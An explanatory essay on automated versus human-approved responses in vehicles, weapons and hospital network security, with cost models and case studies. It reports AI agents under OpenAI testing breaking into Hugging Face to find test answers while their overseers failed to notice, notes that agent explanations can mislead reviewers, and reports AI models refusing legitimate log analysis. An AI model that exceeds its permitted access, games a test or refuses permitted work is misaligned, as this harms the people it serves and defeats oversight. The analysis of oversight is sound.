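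The American position that responsibility stays with commanders, operators and designers is correct in principle, but a court may find none of them guilty if each made a reasonable decision with limited information. The government is still responsible under international law for violations by its forces, although victims may have no court in which to claim compensation.

One response to the moral crumple zone would be to free supervisors from liability. The objection is that they would then take less care. This is plausible for deliberate choices, such as watching television at the wheel, but much less so for attention that fades during a long watch, because fear of punishment can't keep someone alert for hours. In the flight simulation study described earlier, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance.

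If the supervisor alone is liable for an accident, the employer has less reason to pay for a second person or a camera that checks whether the supervisor is watching the road. It makes more sense to hold supervisors liable for reckless choices and organisations liable for staffing, working conditions and the time they give people to respond.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, divides responsibility in a similar way. While an approved car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, and the company responsible for the system answers to the regulator. The person still has to be fit to drive and loses the immunity after failing to take over within the time the car allows. If regulators approved a car that gave too little warning, drivers could be prosecuted for not taking over in time, even though many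 of them couldn't have.

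## What carries over to AI-driven security

Network defense software can also wait for a person's approval before acting, or act unless someone stops it. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons doesn't govern this choice, because it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Each company or hospital therefore picks its own default, often just by configuring a security product.

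### One response to a break-in

Suppose someone signs in to a hospital's network at 2:10 on a Sunday morning with a bookkeeper's password, from a country where the bookkeeper has never worked. Three minutes later, the account starts copying files from a server that holds patient records. An automated response has six steps.

| Step | What the software does | What a person can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
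| Detect | Records the sign-in and the copying as unusual | Decide in advance what counts as unusual |
| Score | Estimates the chance that this is an attack | Add facts the software lacks, such as that the bookkeeper is travelling |
| Choose | Picks an action, such as locking the account, isolating a computer, blocking traffic or shutting down the server | Approve or reject the choice |
| Act | Carries out the action, at once or after a countdown | Veto it during the countdown |
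| Notify | Pages the analyst on call | Check whether the action was right |
| Reverse | Restores access on command or after a set time | Order the reversal, or extend the action |

If the software needs approval and the analyst is asleep, an intruder can keep copying data. A ten-minute countdown lets the analyst veto the action, but the intruder can keep copying during those ten minutes. Security teams can instead let the software act at once and reverse the action if it was wrong, which is level 7 on the ten-level scale. Firing a missile this way would permanently remove the human veto, but unlocking a wrongly locked account an hour later is nearly as good as never having locked it.

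The score depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose that one sign-in in 100,000 is an attacker's, and that the unusual-country alarm goes off for 99% of those and for one in 1,000 harmless sign-ins. Ten million sign-ins would then produce 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. If large-scale copying follows half of the attackers' sign-ins and one in 200 of the harmless ones, it would follow about 50 of the true alarms and 50 of the false ones. The chance of an attack when both signs are present would therefore be roughly 50%. This assumes that the two signs are independent when the sign-in is harmless, which may not hold, because a consultant who has just flown in to start a project could easily trigger both.

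### What each action costs

In the earlier model, acting by default does less harm when the chance of a real threat exceeds F/(F + M). Here M, the harm from not responding to an attack, is 100.

| Action | Harm if there was no attack (F) | Act by default above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock one account | 5 | 4.8% |
| Isolate one computer | 20 | 16.7% |
| Block an outside service that staff use | 50 | 33.3% |
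| Stop a hospital service | 200 | 66.7% |

The unusual country alone would not justify any of these actions. Given the copying as well, the software should lock the account and could isolate the computer, but it should get human approval before stopping the records service.

These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate because a lockout that hardly matters to a bookkeeper at night could be dangerous when a surgeon needs a scan. M also falls after each successful action. If locking the account removes 80% of the expected harm, a shutdown can prevent only the remaining 20 units, and the threshold for stopping the service rises from 67% to 91%.

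How quickly staff reverse an action can matter as much as the kind of action. If stopping the service does 20 units of harm an hour, a ten-hour outage does 200, but one that staff end after 15 minutes does 5, about as much as locking an account. Harm in a hospital doesn't build up that evenly, though, and the first few minutes could be the worst.

### How fast attackers and defenders move

Most figures on attack speed come from companies that sell protection and gain from making attacks look fast. CrowdStrike, an American security company, measures breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to their move to another machine. Its annual reports put the average for criminal intrusions at 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest took 51 seconds in 2024 and 27 seconds in 2025. *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, a blog post by the vendor Zero Hunt, relays another vendor's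 account of a single intrusion on 10 May 2026, in which an AI agent went from first access to stealing a database in under an hour.

If breakout takes 29 minutes, the alarm takes 10 and the isolation command takes one, the analyst has 18 minutes to wake up, read the alert and decide. Nobody could approve anything in time if breakout took 27 seconds.

Defenders' own times are usually much longer. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 went undiscovered for a median of 11 days. In IBM's 2025 survey, breached organisations took an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. The figures aren't directly comparable, because IBM's includes containment and a few very slow cases can raise an average a great deal. But both suggest that many defenders lose far more time by not noticing an attack than by deliberating about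 it, and software that acts without approval still has to detect an intrusion before it can contain it.

### Two and a half days at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. The intrusion at Hugging Face itself began on Saturday 11 July.

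According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the agents went from a first foothold to administrative control of several clusters (groups of servers) in under 13 hours. Hugging Face says they spent roughly two and a half days inside, in an account quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts their last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access.

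It is harder to establish when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts alerts with connecting several signals. According to noze's summary, the company's later technical report describes a weaker performance, in which several monitoring tools produced signals, but their priority stayed too low and they weren't connected while the attack was under way. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the first day. Perhaps a tool raised an alarm on Saturday and people understood its importance only later.

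If an alert had reached a responder early on Saturday, taking half an hour to decide whether to isolate the affected machines would have used about 4% of the 13 hours. The case therefore supports faster alerting more clearly than it supports removing human approval. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also tightened the preset rules on what may run on its clusters.

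Other attackers may leave less time. These agents were looking for answers to a security test, and a Hugging Face employee quoted by Forlini said the agents only simulated their destructive cloud commands. An intruder who wanted to wipe the servers could have done so as soon as they had control.

There was also too much activity for anyone to follow by hand. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. An analyst spending 90 seconds on each would need 440 hours, or 11 working weeks, to read them. Hugging Face reports that AI analysis did in hours what usually takes days. But a responder could stop the attack without judging each action, because cutting network access ended them all. An officer approving a list of human targets has to decide on each name separately.

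The analysis almost failed. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models from Anthropic, which refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. A defence that depends on an outside model needs a tested substitute, just as a drone needs a fallback for a lost link.

OpenAI was supposed to be supervising the agents, and it took even longer to notice. Paganini's *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the news agency's reporting, says that staff found evidence in their logs only on 18–19 July, and that OpenAI ran so many tests at once that people struggled to monitor them closely. OpenAI said the reporting contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them. Willison, drawing on a talk that OpenAI gave, writes that the company linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had ended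 the attack. OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had also missed warning signs for weeks beforehand, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had a long veto window, since it could have stopped its tests at any time, but it didn't know it needed to.

### An update that disabled the computers it protected

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its security software, which runs deep inside Windows. One rule made the software look for a 21st item of data where only 20 existed, and the error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had passed the update. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the update had already disabled about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

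Withdrawing the update was quick, but undoing its effects took days. Many of the computers crashed each time they restarted, before they could receive the correction, so someone had to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes each, the repairs would take about 2.1 million hours of work. An action is reversible only if it leaves the means of reversing it intact. For example, software that isolates a computer must keep open the connection that can end the isolation.

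Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but they couldn't delay or veto detection rules, which the company wanted to deliver quickly to stop new attacks. CrowdStrike has since started releasing rules in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive. If it had first sent this update to an evenly spread 1% of computers and waited an hour, the update would have disabled about 85,000 computers. The other 99% would have received the new protection an hour later, which would have mattered only to customers attacked by the new method during that hour.

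The outage is imperfect evidence about automated response, because CrowdStrike was distributing a precautionary update rather than reacting to an intrusion on each customer's network, and no AI chose the action. But any defence that sends the same instruction to every machine could fail in the same way.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

An analyst defending a network has some of the same difficulties as the crew of an air-defence battery. The fastest intrusions leave only seconds to respond, and several may arrive at once. Most alarms are false, so the analyst gets used to dismissing them. If the software has locked the right account every night for six months, the analyst probably checks its decisions less carefully, as the volunteers did with their reliable engine gauges. These similarities are strong because they come mainly from human attention, which works the same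 way in both jobs.

Security software and air defense differ more in the consequences of acting. An analyst can unlock an account that the software locked by mistake, but nobody can undo an interceptor's hit on an airliner. A cyberattack may also do permanent harm, because nobody can make stolen medical records private again. When a brief mistaken lockout would cause only inconvenience and a delay could expose such records, the case for letting software act before a person reviews the decision is stronger than it was for Patriot in 2003.

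Unlike the terrain that triggers a fighter's automatic pull-up, an attacker may also want the defence to react. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username can keep its owner out. The alarm is correct, because someone is attacking, but the automatic response does the damage. If an attacker provoked the hospital's software into locking 1,000 accounts at 5 units each, the loss would be 5,000, or 50 times the harm assumed for the original attack. A cap of 20 automatic locks an hour would limit the loss to 100 an hour. However, an intruder who had stolen 30 passwords could then keep using ten of them until a person stepped in or the next hour began.

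Errors can also spread much further on a network. The software on 10,000 computers may share one faulty rule. If that rule isolates them all, at a loss of 20 units each, the total loss is 200,000 units. Every Patriot battery could share a faulty classification rule, but each one could make the mistake only when an aircraft flew past.

Perhaps the most serious difference is that AI-driven security has no physical threshold for acting. An F-16's computer can calculate the last moment at which a pull-up will still work. A security program can't calculate the last moment at which locking an account will still stop an intruder, because the intruder's goal and progress are unknown. Most unusual behaviour on a network is also much more ambiguous than terrain in an aircraft's path, though a few signals are nearly as clear. For example, if a security team creates a decoy account that no employee has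 any reason to use, a sign-in to it is very probably hostile.

### People who supervise AI agents

Some security products now investigate alerts and choose responses using AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps. Most research on the people who supervise such agents covers office work and programming, so it applies to security only indirectly.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users approve one prompt after another until they stop reading them, which the paper calls approval fatigue. They also have to follow a long stream of plans, tool calls and explanations while trying to get their own work done. An agent's explanation may not reflect what drove its action, so even a careful reader can be misled. The paper is a review and an argument with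 no new experiment, and much of its support comes from the older automation research that began with Bainbridge. Two of the three writers work at Hugging Face.

The paper also cites interviews in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed code that passed its tests was correct. A security analyst could likewise approve a sensible-looking plan without checking which computers it will affect.

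Anthropic's usage data offer some evidence on how people supervise agents when they can choose how. In a February 2026 study of its programming agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The study doesn't show whether they caught more mistakes that way, and a programmer can usually undo a bad edit.

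*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the task more interesting, and a way to share examples gave them a sense of community. They still doubted their influence, which was reasonable because the lecturer had used their feedback to update the assistant only once.

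A study of eight tutors can't establish how security analysts behave, and the tutors reviewed past conversations, with no attack in progress. The study does suggest an easy improvement for security teams, which is to tell analysts what happened after each veto. An analyst who cancels a lockout and never hears whether the sign-in was harmless can't learn from the decision.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes moving approval out of individual agents into a separate shared service. An organisation would use the service to define when an agent must request approval, who should answer, what kind of answer is needed and which channel to use. A hospital could then apply one rule to every agent, such as requiring a duty manager's approval before any of them stops a clinical service.

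Their design also uses past approvals to decide what to automate next, because an action people repeatedly approve may be safe without their approval. That inference fails if they approved it out of fatigue. If a tired analyst accepts 300 lockouts without reading them, the service could then remove the last check. Adding known errors to the queue would help here, as it would for people who approve military targets.

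### What official guidance allows

The incident-response guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in April 2025 allows security tools to contain an attack automatically and also allows responders to choose the action themselves. Each organisation decides when to use which.

In December 2025, American, Australian and allied cyber agencies issued more cautious joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run power stations, factories and water plants. They advised operators to keep people in the loop for important decisions, and said that large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in these plants. This fits the cost model, because shutting down a water plant unnecessarily does far more harm than locking an account. However, the agencies based their advice on judgment rather than a comparison of plants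 with and without human approval.

The weapons directive is still a useful source of design ideas. The Department of Defense requires a weapon's display to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform itself. A security console with several automatic modes needs to show this too.

### Lessons and the precedents behind them

| Lesson for network defence | Precedent | How well the evidence supports it |
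| --- | --- | --- |
| Act without asking when the action is narrow, brief and easy to undo | Automatic ground collision avoidance and emergency braking | Strong for physical threats; on networks the trigger is less certain |
| Wait longer before acting on less urgent alarms | Defibrillators in the MADIT-RIT trial | A randomised trial, but an intruder can use the delay and a heart rhythm can't |
| Choose the default for each kind of threat, not for the whole system | Patriot in 2003 | A few shootdowns that investigators studied closely |
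| Show the analyst which mode is active | The F/A-18 that Patriot shot down | One case, with conflicting accounts |
| Limit how many requests each analyst gets | Fan-out experiments with simulated drones | Consistent, but from small studies of a different task |
| Provide one control that stops automatic actions and leaves manual tools working | The 737 MAX cutout switches | Two well-investigated crashes; the detail will differ on a network |
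| Release changes in stages | The CrowdStrike outage | One case, but in the same field and with a clear cause |
| Page a person quickly when several weak signals point the same way | Hugging Face | One case, mostly from the company's own account |

The lessons about limiting damage are easier to apply than those about timing. A security team can cap the number of automatic lockouts without knowing how common attacks are. To choose the best delay before each lockout, it would need good estimates of p, F and M, and would have to keep revising them as attackers changed their methods.

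### The case for wider autonomous response

Supporters of autonomous response can point out that requiring approval often means no response at night, when nobody is on duty to give it. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A small hospital may not be able to afford that. If its software needs approval to act, an intruder who breaks in on a Saturday night could go unstopped until Monday.

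AI also lets attackers try more things at once. Investigators recovered 7,677 actions that the agents took on 11 July alone, an average of one every 11 seconds. Defenders can hire more people, but not as fast as an attacker can start more copies of a program.

In IBM's 2025 survey, organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security identified and contained breaches about 80 days sooner than those that used none. IBM sells such tools, and the heavy users may also have had bigger budgets and better staff. The figure combines automation that helps analysts notice and investigate attacks with automation that acts by itself, so it doesn't measure how much the second kind contributes.

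The argument is strongest for actions that do little harm when they are mistaken. At a threshold of 4.8%, a system that locks accounts by default can be wrong 19 times out of 20 and still do less harm than one that never locks them. But if the lockouts lead employees to share passwords or demand exemptions, the harm from a false alarm is larger than the assumed 5, and the threshold rises.

### The case for approval

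A human approver may know something that explains an alarm. An engineer moving a hospital's files to a new server over a weekend produces many of the same signs as a thief, but the colleague who scheduled the move can dismiss the alert at once. Similarly, some students in the Tomahawk experiment had intelligence that the computer couldn't use. An approver who sees only the software's score adds much less.

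Approval also slows an error down. A program with a faulty rule can isolate 10,000 computers in a minute, while an analyst approving each isolation would probably notice something odd within the first few dozen. That protection disappears if the analyst can approve them all with a single button.

Supporters of approval can also cite the Hugging Face case, since the agents needed hours to gain broad control, but it doesn't support their position on intrusions that take 27 seconds. The disagreement is partly about which kind of attack will be typical. Vendors publish average and record intrusion times, but nobody has good public data on how the whole range is changing.

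A security team could also let the software act at once and have the action expire unless a person renews it. The hospital's software might cut off the records service for 30 minutes and page the analyst. An outage does 20 units of harm an hour, so a false alarm would do 10 units if nobody answered. If the pause prevented all the harm from an attack, the threshold for acting would fall from 67% to 9%. But the pause prevents that much only if somebody answers, because otherwise the service comes back with the intruder still inside. An account with a stolen password should therefore stay locked until a person resets it, while a service that patients depend on might reasonably come back automatically.
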